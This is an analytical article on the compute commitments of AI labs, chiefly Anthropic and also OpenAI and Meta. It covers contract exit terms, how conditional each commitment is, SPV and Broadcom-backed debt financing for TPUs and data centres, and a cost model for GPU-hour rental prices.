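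SpaceX and Anthropic have rewritten their agreement at least once since May. The price more than doubled, and each side must now wait longer before it can leave.

| | 20 May 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the terms | SpaceX's prospectus | SpaceX's final prospectus | Anthropic's prospectus |
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
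| Total | Nearly $45 billion | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| First notice | No initial period given | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

The May total comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The original clause, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, allowed either party to leave on 90 days' notice and did not mention an initial period. Cape Fear Advisors compared the June and October terms. The June range is 35 to 37 months at the full rate, for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs.

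Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver all the capacity in December 2026. If either side gave notice as early as possible, the first agreement would end in early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. From December onwards, Anthropic would have to pay:

- December to March, both agreements: 4 × $3.1 billion = $12.4 billion
- April and May, the second agreement: somewhere between nothing and 2 × $3.1 billion = $6.2 billion, because Anthropic hasn't published how the monthly fee divides between the two

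Between $12 billion and $19 billion of the payments after November is firm, or 10–15% of the $120.5 billion ceiling. Anthropic also owes the fees for the months when SpaceX was still adding capacity. A report that Anthropic "will pay SpaceX $120.5 billion" is right only if neither company leaves the agreement for almost three years.

There seems to be no penalty for leaving. In June, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that either party could exercise its right to leave "without adverse contractual consequences". It was explaining why it hadn't filed the contracts as public exhibits. Companies must file contracts on which their business substantially depends, and SpaceX argued that an agreement so easy to leave could not be one of them. As a result, outsiders know the terms only from the two companies' summaries.

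SpaceX's accounts suggest that Anthropic is paying for the compute. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX received $5.03 billion of its revenue, or about $1.68 billion a month, from a customer it calls Customer B, which Bloomberg reported on 29 October is Anthropic. The monthly figure falls between the June and October rates, as expected if SpaceX was still adding capacity. Anthropic separately reported $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the same quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

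Anthropic says it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own leased sites open. Cape Fear Advisors therefore expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX agreements first. But the long-term capacity has to be available before that happens, and much of it depends on whether other companies can build it.

### Contracts that depend on the supplier

A large contract can still be weak. Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, a London-based cloud company, about $45 billion over six years for around 460 megawatts in the first building of Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026). Nscale has to raise the money for the project, but its contract only obliges it to use "best efforts", which means it must try but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

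Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, put one year of the contract at about 23 times Nscale's revenue. In September, Nscale filed for its own public share sale (Deutscher, 2026, *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*). A supplier that small must persuade investors to pay for nearly everything it has promised.

According to the 2 November filing, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, almost all of the reported deal, ends if Lambda doesn't secure its lease on one facility. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) reports that Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency mining company, is developing the site in Nueces County, Texas.

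AMD and Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 GW of AMD's MI450 GPUs. The 2 GW is a maximum, and the November filing adds conditions on pricing, financing, purchases and capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A gigawatt figure in an announcement like this is therefore closer to a plan than to an order.

The largest item in this group is the additional TPU capacity that Anthropic has committed to buy from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic estimates it will pay $125 billion to $150 billion. The amount depends on how much capacity the suppliers deliver, what they charge, how Anthropic deploys the capacity and whether the parties meet certain conditions. Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its table of contractual obligations.

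Anthropic's prospectus does not name every supplier. It omits Akamai, best known for delivering web content, which reported a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion over seven years. The contract is worth about $1.66 billion a year, or 39% of Akamai's annual revenue, and Akamai had to tell its investors about it. It makes up little more than 1% of Anthropic's total commitments. CoreWeave has also announced an agreement with Anthropic, but neither company's regulatory filings give its size.

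Conditions like these put Anthropic at risk too. In the November amendment, it warned that if its suppliers' financing fails, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A lab might avoid a payment this way but still be worse off, because it would have fewer machines than it had planned to use.

### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

Six totals have circulated since the autumn, and they measure different things.

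| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | Before the public filing | Compute deals signed over 11 months, in a press count |
| At least $518 billion | Before the public filing | Spending with six partners over a decade, in a confidential draft prospectus |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of commitments plus the later TPU capacity |
| About $750 billion | 26–27 October | Cloud purchases and chip leases, and apparently the later TPU capacity |
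| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases signed by 30 September or since |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same measure, updated |

The first figure is from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. The second is from a draft that Reuters saw, reported in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. They are only $1 billion apart, but the sources describe them differently, so the near match may be a coincidence.

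Forlini reached $542–567 billion by adding the $125–150 billion TPU estimate to $417 billion of other commitments. She dated the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which looks like a mistake. According to Global Data Center Hub, on that date Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started. By 30 June 2026, the purchase commitments had risen to $265.6 billion and the leases to $321.4 billion. Agreements signed or amended after June added about $245 billion more.

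The figure of about $750 billion starts from a narrower one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases. This includes $389.9 billion for four suppliers, and the arithmetic matches the October terms:

- $114.5 billion (Google) + $110.0 billion (Amazon) + $44.9 billion (Microsoft) + $120.5 billion (SpaceX) = $389.9 billion
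- $475 billion − $389.9 billion ≈ $85 billion for Nscale and Lambda

Kahn then added chip leases to reach as much as $750 billion, and Bishop (2026), in *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*, put the total at more than $750 billion. The $475 billion, five years of equipment rent ($125.2 billion before interest) and the top of the TPU estimate add up to almost exactly $750 billion. If the figure was calculated this way, it combines firm minimums, a ceiling that either side can cancel and an estimate.

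Only the last two totals are Anthropic's own. They are larger than the earlier ones mainly because they include more kinds of contract. The three cloud minimums, the SpaceX ceiling, the Nscale and Lambda contracts, and $161.2 billion of equipment leases through Broadcom add up to about $643 billion. The remaining $250 billion or so of the $895.4 billion total would have to come from data centre leases, power, AMD's chips, smaller suppliers and perhaps some of the later TPU capacity, so adding the TPU estimate to that total could count some of that capacity twice.

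The total for Anthropic's obligations rose from $567 billion to $895.4 billion in one week, mostly because of wider counting rather than new obligations. The increase from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion took eight days and amounts to 0.6%.

### How much of Anthropic's total is firm, and when it falls due

Anthropic reported in its 2 November amendment that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, belongs to arrangements that someone has a right to terminate or that must meet a condition before they begin, such as the supplier's ability to obtain financing, facilities or regulatory approval. Anthropic treats the remaining 76%, about $682 billion, as neither terminable nor conditional.

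The firm share may be smaller than 76%, because most of the SpaceX spending seems to fall outside the $213.8 billion. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of that amount in the 12 months to September 2027, while SpaceX would charge more than that in two months at full delivery. Anthropic also described the $213.8 billion as covering "exercisable" termination rights, and in November 2026 nobody could yet exercise those in the SpaceX agreements. If the $895.4 billion includes the SpaceX contracts at their ceiling, about $90 billion more could be cancelled after the first notice dates, which would bring the uncertain share to about a third.

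Anthropic can't choose to avoid the uncertain payments. If Nscale raises its money and Lambda secures its building, Anthropic has to go through with both contracts, even if it no longer wants the capacity. Suppliers can find financing in a boom, when Anthropic probably wants everything it ordered. In a slump, some would fail to meet their conditions, which would reduce Anthropic's bill just as its own revenue came under pressure. The three cloud minimums offer no such relief, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft are unlikely to lack the money to deliver.

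The 10 November amendment gives the latest payment schedule, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports:

- October 2026 to September 2027: $70.7 billion
- October 2027 to December 2030: $451.6 billion − $70.7 billion = $380.9 billion, or about $117 billion a year
- 2031 to 2045: $900.9 billion − $451.6 billion = $449.3 billion, or about $30 billion a year on average

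The first year's payments are almost twice Anthropic's recent spending rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Payments are largest in the three years after that. The schedule runs to 2045 because some power and data centre contracts last 20 years.

The near-term payments are also the most binding. In the 2 November version, 6% of the money due in the first 12 months was conditional or terminable, as Anthropic defines those terms, compared with about 25% of the money due later. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can cover the first year without new revenue. Suppliers have a contractual right to be paid in 2030, but Anthropic will need far more customers by then to have the money.

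### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI and its suppliers announced sums and dates for their agreements but very few exit terms. The best evidence of how binding the agreements are comes from the suppliers' accounts. American companies report their remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue they have not yet earned. This figure excludes optional purchases and generally excludes revenue for any period after the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty.

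Oracle is OpenAI's largest supplier by announced value. OpenAI said in September 2025 that its agreement with Oracle for 4.5 GW was worth more than $300 billion over five years. Oracle's remaining performance obligations rose from $138 billion at the end of May 2025 to $455 billion at the end of August. Oracle signed other large contracts that quarter, but the $317 billion increase is hard to explain unless Oracle counted most of the OpenAI agreement as a firm contract.

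Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In return for this and other terms, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it bid first to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft reported $625 billion of commercial obligations at the end of December 2025 and said that about 45% came from OpenAI. That is roughly $281 billion, enough to cover the whole Azure purchase and some older contracts.

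OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of AWS services over seven years, mainly for access to Nvidia GPUs. In February 2026 the companies expanded the agreement by $100 billion over eight years, and the expansion includes about 2 GW of Trainium capacity.

CoreWeave's three 2025 agreements with OpenAI total $22.4 billion: $11.9 billion in March, $4.0 billion in May and $6.5 billion in September. CoreWeave gives each amount as "up to", but describes its committed contracts in general as take-or-pay. Both can be true if OpenAI must pay for whatever capacity CoreWeave delivers, whether or not OpenAI uses it, and pays less if CoreWeave delivers less.

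OpenAI's chip partnerships were less binding when it announced them. It had signed an agreement with AMD for 6 GW, but only the first gigawatt had a start date, in the second half of 2026. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to acquire AMD shares as OpenAI deployed more chips, which encouraged further deployment but did not require it. OpenAI had signed a term sheet with Broadcom for 10 GW of custom accelerators.

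The amount named in a letter of intent can be much larger than the investment that follows. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems went into use. Two months later, Nvidia warned its shareholders that the companies might never reach a final agreement. In February 2026, it invested $30 billion instead, as part of a larger funding round.

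OpenAI's overall target also fell. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Its agreements with Oracle, Microsoft, AWS and CoreWeave then came to about $610 billion, less than half of that. Much of the rest must have been for chips and sites that OpenAI had not yet firmly ordered. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030.

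The lower figure suggests that the $1.4 trillion was never a minimum. But it covers a shorter period, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI cancelled $800 billion of contracts. Some plans did shrink. For example, Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a proposed expansion of their site in Abilene, Texas.

The Oracle agreement alone would average $60 billion a year over its five years, more than the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on all its compute in 2026. As with Anthropic, most of the money falls due later, and OpenAI's payments will be much larger once the contracted capacity opens.

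### Meta's rented capacity

Meta also rents large amounts of compute, and two of its suppliers have published terms. CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Meta had committed to pay it up to $14.2 billion through December 2031, with an option to buy more.

In March 2026, Nebius announced a less usual arrangement with Meta. Meta agreed to buy $12 billion of dedicated capacity over five years. It also agreed to buy up to $15 billion of capacity on other clusters, which Nebius will first offer to other customers, if they don't take it. Meta may therefore spend less than the additional $15 billion, but Nebius can count on selling that capacity.

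## How long contracts pay for new data centres

A supplier like Nebius can borrow against a commitment like Meta's. Most of the gigawatts that labs have signed for had not been built when they signed, because hardly anyone builds on that scale without a committed customer. Based on the debt that Epoch AI traced for Anthropic's sites, a gigawatt costs roughly $45 billion, with up to $34.5 billion for the chips and $10.6 billion for the buildings. Few suppliers have that much money, so they borrow it from lenders, who want a tenant that has agreed to pay for years.

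This explains the length of the contracts much better than the drawbacks of spot instances do. The lab has to stay until its payments have repaid the loans. SpaceX could rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic on 90 days' notice because it had already built the cluster and, as Cape Fear Advisors points out, it borrows against its own business. A developer with one tenant and no other income would struggle to get a loan if its contract had the same notice period.

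### The TPU lease, step by step

In June 2026, Apollo (2026), an investment company, announced a $35 billion transaction to supply Anthropic with TPUs. The exact amount of debt is $34.5 billion, and the money moves like this:

1. Anthropic commits to lease more than 1 GW of TPU systems for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, borrows from investors led by Apollo's funds, with Blackstone and several banks.
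3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and the company buys the racks.
4. Anthropic pays rent to the company.
5. The company uses the rent to pay interest and repay the lenders.

A company of this kind is called a special purpose vehicle, or SPV. It holds the racks, the lease and the debt and does nothing else, so lenders know exactly which payments and machines they have a claim on. Releasing the money in stages also keeps the debt from getting far ahead of the equipment that secures it. About $24 billion should be released by summer 2027.

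To repay all the debt in five years, the rent has to average $6.9 billion a year before interest. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme in November 2025, so lenders were relying on future growth. Most of them wanted someone else to share the risk. Broadcom, which earns money from every TPU rack, agreed to do so for $30 billion of the debt.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Repayment |
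|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Suppose the SPV still owed $20 billion to the A1 and A2 lenders and $3 billion to the B lenders, and the racks sold for $8 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would get the $8 billion, Broadcom would owe them the other $12 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing. Broadcom's payout is capped at $29 billion, which is presumably why Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counts $29 billion of the debt as guaranteed rather than $30 billion.

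The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise is worth less than this to Anthropic, because part of the difference pays the B lenders for being repaid last.

A second financing, nearly twice as large, followed on 26 October. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new SPV that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. The three banks are arranging the debt with the first claim on the assets, and Blackstone has committed to lend money that ranks behind it. Broadcom is providing "residual value support" equal to the banks' part of the financing. That usually means a promise that used equipment will be worth at least a set amount. Such a promise matters here because the chips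 may be two generations old when the lease ends.

### Google's promise to cover the rent

Developers finance the buildings with separate loans. They raised about $15.2 billion for five sites before construction began. Each developer owns its data centre through a project company, which collects the rent from Fluidstack.

| Site | Developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
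| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
| All five | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

The higher debt per megawatt at River Bend and Meridian Arc could reflect more expensive construction, or developers putting in less of their own money.

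Google provides the backstop here because it also benefits when Anthropic uses more TPUs. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack has a ten-year lease with two options to extend it by five years. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for the backstop.

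Google's backstop takes effect only when the lease on a building begins, so it doesn't protect lenders if TeraWulf finishes late. TeraWulf has promised to fund completion itself. Lenders charge 7.75% on this debt, two percentage points more than on the A2 chip debt. Epoch AI suggests the risk of delay is part of the reason.

If tenants pay their rent, it looks more than enough to cover the interest owed to lenders. 22V Research (2026) estimates that a powered shell, a building with a working power supply but no computers, rents for about $2 million per megawatt a year. At that rate Lake Mariner would bring in about $756 million a year, three times the $248 million of interest on its debt, though its actual rent may differ.

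Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of a US data centre provider's contract to buy power, according to Global Data Center Hub. Under its 20-year power and site contracts, Anthropic must also pay uncapped fuel costs and rents that rise annually. A gas plant takes decades to pay for, so its builder needs a customer for about that long. The data centre's chips will be replaced several times before the power contract ends.

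### Paying rent with notes

Anthropic can also put off paying rent in cash. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, as payment on an equipment lease. According to Rijo's (2026) review of the contract, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Anthropic issues a note to settle a quarterly rent bill and then owes Broadcom that amount as debt, without ever receiving cash for the note.

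The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic doesn't pay the interest in cash either. It goes onto the debt every quarter, so Anthropic soon owes interest on the interest:

- 9% ÷ 4 = 2.25% a quarter
- 1.0225 multiplied by itself 20 times ≈ 1.56, so a debt left alone for five years grows by 56%

The effect on the whole facility depends on when Anthropic draws on it. The table shows the case in which Anthropic draws the full $42 billion and repays nothing for five years, the length of the lease. The notes may run for a different period.

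| When Anthropic issues the notes | Debt after five years | Interest included |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 20 quarters | $52.3 billion | $10.3 billion |
| Over the first seven quarters | $60.0 billion | $18.0 billion |
| All at the start | $65.5 billion | $23.5 billion |

The seven-quarter case is roughly what would happen if Anthropic paid all its rent with notes until they ran out. The lease costs $125.2 billion over five years, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, or about $6.3 billion a quarter. In the last row, Anthropic would issue every note at the start at the 13% rate and owe about $79.6 billion. This is only an upper limit, because Anthropic can't use a note to pay rent that isn't due yet.

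Nine per cent is more than even the unsupported B lenders charge. Anthropic might still want the money if customers' payments arrived later than the rent bills. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, which would shrink existing shareholders' stakes. Anthropic said in its filing that it didn't expect to sell any notes before its public share sale, and its cash reserves gave it no pressing need to.

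The facility would be much less useful in a crisis, because some defaults could make a large part of the lease payments due immediately while limiting Anthropic's ability to cover them with notes. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

### Anthropic Direct and its lease totals

Under Anthropic Direct, the lab leases its sites and its chips under separate contracts instead of ordering both together from a cloud company. This gives the lab more control over who can get near its model weights.

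Separating the site from the chips helps because sites take longer to prepare and cost far less. Anthropic generally has to order compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, and a new power supply can take years. A gigawatt of powered shell costs about $2 billion a year on 22V Research's estimates, compared with $16 billion for full compute at the prices in the Nscale and Lambda deals. Anthropic can therefore hold a site for about an eighth of the cost of a full reservation and decide later which chips to install and how many.

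A mistake still costs $2 billion a year per gigawatt, and site leases last longer than chip leases. Anthropic's choice of chips is also limited, because it has already signed for $125.2 billion of TPU rent. 22V Research expects Broadcom-made chips to exceed 70% of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade. Cooling and power equipment installed for one kind of rack may not suit another.

Press reports disagree about what the $125.2 billion covers. Forlini describes it as the rent for Anthropic Direct as a whole, while KSL ties it to the five-year TPU lease. KSL's description fits better, because Broadcom's equipment leases run for five years and many of the site leases run for ten or 20 years. Forlini also dates Anthropic Direct's contracts from around 30 September 2026, but Broadcom's note agreement took effect six months earlier and Anthropic's first site of this kind opened during the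 year.

The November totals include $161.2 billion of equipment leases through Broadcom, $36 billion more than the TPU figure of $125.2 billion. Interest could explain the gap. The TPU figure excludes it, and repaying $125.2 billion in five equal yearly instalments at 9% would add almost $36 billion. Alternatively, the TPU figure may leave out the $34.5 billion financing announced in June, which is close to the size of the gap.

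The largest lease figure, $321.4 billion, covers leases that had not started by the end of June and begin between 2026 and 2028. If it includes the whole Broadcom lease, between $160 billion and $196 billion is left for buildings, power and other equipment. Adding the three figures together would count the same chips two or three times.

### What delays or stops a site

Signing early doesn't guarantee that equipment arrives on time. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that transformers, turbines, generators and substations can take years to obtain. Anthropic paid to take over orders for 1.7 GW of gas generators that OnePWR Solutions, a Texas supplier, had placed with Caterpillar, but it still expects to wait up to two years for them. It also expects competition for gas and pipeline space in the areas where data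 centres can generate their own power.

Because Anthropic has separate contracts for sites and chips, it also has to coordinate their schedules, which a cloud company would normally do. It may have nowhere to install its racks if a building is late, or may pay for an empty hall if the racks are late.

Some sites may never get their loans, which would put part of Anthropic's $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable commitments in doubt. On 25 October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that "debt markets have almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that rely on AI data centres for their revenue. Musk had an interest in making this claim, because his own company rents compute to Anthropic and competes with the neoclouds he was writing about. The $63 billion financing came a day later, which is evidence against his claim. But Broadcom backed much of that deal, and the same banks might refuse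 to lend to a small neocloud without a rich backer.

Contracts may also excuse a late supplier through a force majeure clause, which releases a company from its deadlines when events outside its control, such as a natural disaster, stop it from meeting them. Oracle reportedly issued a force majeure notice over a site meant for OpenAI. If the claim holds, the customer usually can't collect damages for the delay, and a lab still has to find the computing power elsewhere.

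Short-term compute can be expensive. Anthropic relied heavily on it in the third quarter of 2026 and spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. It blamed the higher price of short-term capacity for much of its operating loss.

### Are suppliers paying for their own sales?

Broadcom sells chips for Anthropic's use, backs the debt used to buy them and will lend Anthropic the money to rent them. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic cloud services and own stakes in it. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue targets, according to Rijo. Amazon provides a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Nvidia made a similar arrangement when it invested in OpenAI, one of the largest buyers of its chips.

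Critics worry that this inflates demand. A supplier can report strong sales that it partly funded itself, and other companies then build factories and data centres to match. In *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, Campbell and Pau call Broadcom's backstop risky. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at Rothschild & Co, told Reuters there was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing.

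The best reply is that real customers are paying Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $17.0 billion of revenue and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Some of those customers are also its suppliers, but Anthropic could pay these bills without using any of Broadcom's notes. Investors also lent $4.5 billion against the TPU lease with no promise from Broadcom, so at least some outsiders were willing to rely on Anthropic and the racks alone for repayment.

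That answer is good for the compute Anthropic uses now but much weaker for the payments of more than $100 billion a year that begin in late 2027, which today's revenue could not cover. The unsupported $4.5 billion was only 13% of the TPU debt, and its lenders wanted 8.5% interest.

The backstops are weaker than their size suggests because Anthropic's failure would also hurt Broadcom's own business. Reuters reported that Anthropic is likely to become Broadcom's largest customer for AI chips in 2027. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose those orders while having to cover the lenders' losses, and it would have to sell used racks in a market with one fewer big buyer. Any notes it held would also be worth much less. In its accounts to 3 May 2026, Broadcom (2026) reported $19.6 billion in cash and $66.7 billion of debt, and warned that backstops could increase its exposure to customers' defaults.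 It also generated $18.8 billion of cash from its operations in six months, so it could probably absorb a $29 billion loss spread over several years.

Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom want their platform to finance more than 20 GW for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI through 2028. Broadcom could not support all of that as heavily as the first gigawatt, because it would have to back up to $600 billion of debt. Epoch AI expects lenders to become more comfortable as the early leases pay out, and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. That seems right for the deals already signed. For the full 20 GW, lenders would have to accept far more of the risk, and most of them will have to decide before the first five-year lease is half over.

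## What an hour of reserved compute costs

A seller that borrows to build a data centre has to charge roughly $3 to $5 per GPU-hour for a current Nvidia chip to repay the loan. Market prices can be well above or below this. In late November 2026, a B200 rented for about $9.50 an hour, while Microsoft had agreed to pay the equivalent of about $2.30 an hour for similar chips under a five-year contract it signed a year earlier.

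### What the seller has to recover

The price a seller needs is its yearly cost divided by the GPU-hours it sells in a year:

price = (K × a + S + H + E) ÷ (N × 8,760 × u)

- K is the purchase price of a server and its share of the network.
- a converts that price into equal yearly payments that include interest. At an interest rate r over Y years of use, a = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−Y).
- S is the yearly cost of staff and repairs, H is the rent for the building and its power supply, and E is the electricity bill.
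- N is the number of GPUs in the server, and u is the share of hours that customers pay for.

*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on how cloud companies bill for AI models, assumes 9.33% interest, five years of use, yearly operating costs of 3.5% of the purchase price, and hosting at $150 a month per kilowatt. With a $285,000 eight-GPU server, networking and storage adding 18% to that price, and the GPUs in use 70% of the time, the cost is $2.40 per GPU-hour before electricity.

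A B200 server costs about twice as much. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) cites a quote of $600,000 for an eight-GPU system, including networking hardware. The server draws up to 14.3 kW, or 15.7 kW with a 10% allowance for other equipment. With the same interest rate and hosting charge, and electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the yearly costs are:

| Cost | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Server and networking, with interest | $600,000 × 0.2593 | $155,600 |
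| Staff and repairs | $600,000 × 3.5% | $21,000 |
| Building, cooling and power supply | 15.7 kW × $150 × 12 months | $28,300 |
| Electricity | 15.7 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.15 | $20,700 |
| Total | | $225,600 |

Eight GPUs provide 70,080 GPU-hours a year. The seller therefore needs to charge $3.22 per GPU-hour if it sells every hour and $4.60 if it sells 70% of them.

A large buyer would pay less than the price quoted for a single server. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the capital cost of a 72-GPU Nvidia rack at $4.5 million, including its share of the data centre, and the running costs at $190,000 a year. With these figures, the same formula gives $2.15 per GPU-hour if the seller sells every hour and $3.07 if it sells 70% of them. At the on-demand prices of January 2026, a rack that was always rented could earn back its capital cost in less than a year.

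Interest makes up about $0.51 of the $3.22, and some published estimates leave it out. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) estimates $1.89 an hour for an H100, based on a $400,000 system and after subtracting the system's possible resale value. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) estimates $0.78 an hour for a cheaper GPU, which costs about $17,000, by spreading its price over three years and adding electricity and maintenance. These are reasonable costs for an owner who paid cash for the hardware and already has a building, but a neocloud that borrowed to pay for its hardware and building would lose money at those prices.

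### Why a longer contract lowers the price a seller needs

A take-or-pay contract removes the seller's risk of unpaid idle hours and makes lenders more comfortable. It also fixes how many years of income the seller can expect from the chips. The table applies each of these effects to the B200 server. In the take-or-pay rows, the seller does not count on any income from the chips after the contract ends.

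| Contract | Hours sold | Interest rate | Years to recover the cost | Price needed per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand | 70% | 9.33% | 5 | $4.60 |
| One-year take-or-pay | 100% | 9.33% | 1 | $10.36 |
| Three-year take-or-pay | 100% | 9.33% | 3 | $4.40 |
| Five-year take-or-pay | 100% | 9.33% | 5 | $3.22 |
| Five-year take-or-pay, strong buyer | 100% | 7.1% | 5 | $3.09 |

The one-year row is an extreme case because it assumes a B200 is worthless after a year, which nobody expects. But it shows how much the price of a short contract depends on the seller's guess about the next customer. A seller might accept $4 if confident of finding one, but would want far more otherwise.

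Cheaper borrowing makes much less difference. IREN, a data centre company that used to mine bitcoin, pays 7.05–7.12% on the debt behind its Microsoft contract and 9.0% on debt for customers with weaker credit, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In the example, a gap of that size changes the cost by only $0.13 an hour.

The hourly price also leaves out the cost of paying in advance. Under IREN's recent contracts, customers prepay 45–55% of the cost of the GPUs before the service starts, whereas Microsoft prepaid about a third. A lab that prepays is in effect lending its supplier money. Prepaying half the price of the B200 server would tie up $300,000, and the first year's interest on that at 9.33% would add another $0.40 per GPU-hour.

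### Market prices in late 2026

The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 belong to the newer Blackwell generation. In each pair, the higher-numbered chip has more memory.

The November prices below come mainly from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The lowest listings come from GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which covers on-demand, spot and reserved offers from more than 35 providers.

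| GPU | Lowest listing, September | Market price, late November |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $0.16 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $1.00 | $6.53–6.88 |
| B200 | $3.06 | $9.52 |
| B300 | $3.51 | $10.85 |

The lowest listings are the closest thing here to a spot price, and a lab can ignore most of them. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, $0.16 an hour would not cover an H100's electricity. Such offers are probably for odd machines that would otherwise sit idle.

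On-demand prices depend heavily on the type of seller. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on an AI research assistant, reports H100 prices of $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist clouds and $7 to $11 from hyperscalers, based on price pages checked in September. Large customers rarely pay a hyperscaler's list price.

The latest public price for an H100 on a one-year term is $2.35 an hour, from the end of March. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes price indices for most Nvidia and AMD chips, at terms from on-demand to five years, but the firm shares most of these indices only with its clients.

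Multi-year prices have to come from the contracts, which usually state capacity in megawatts rather than chips. The table converts the prices that Cape Fear Advisors collected into per-chip prices, using the earlier figure of about 478,000 Nvidia GB200s per gigawatt of IT power.

| Commitment | Price per megawatt-year | Approximate price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months, CoreWeave's contracts in the third quarter | About $40 million | $9.50 |
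| 3 years, IREN's recent contracts | Over $20 million | Over $4.80 |
| 5 years, Nvidia renting from IREN | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.30–4.50 |
| 5 years or more, average of Nscale's contracts | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
| 5 years, Microsoft renting from IREN | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

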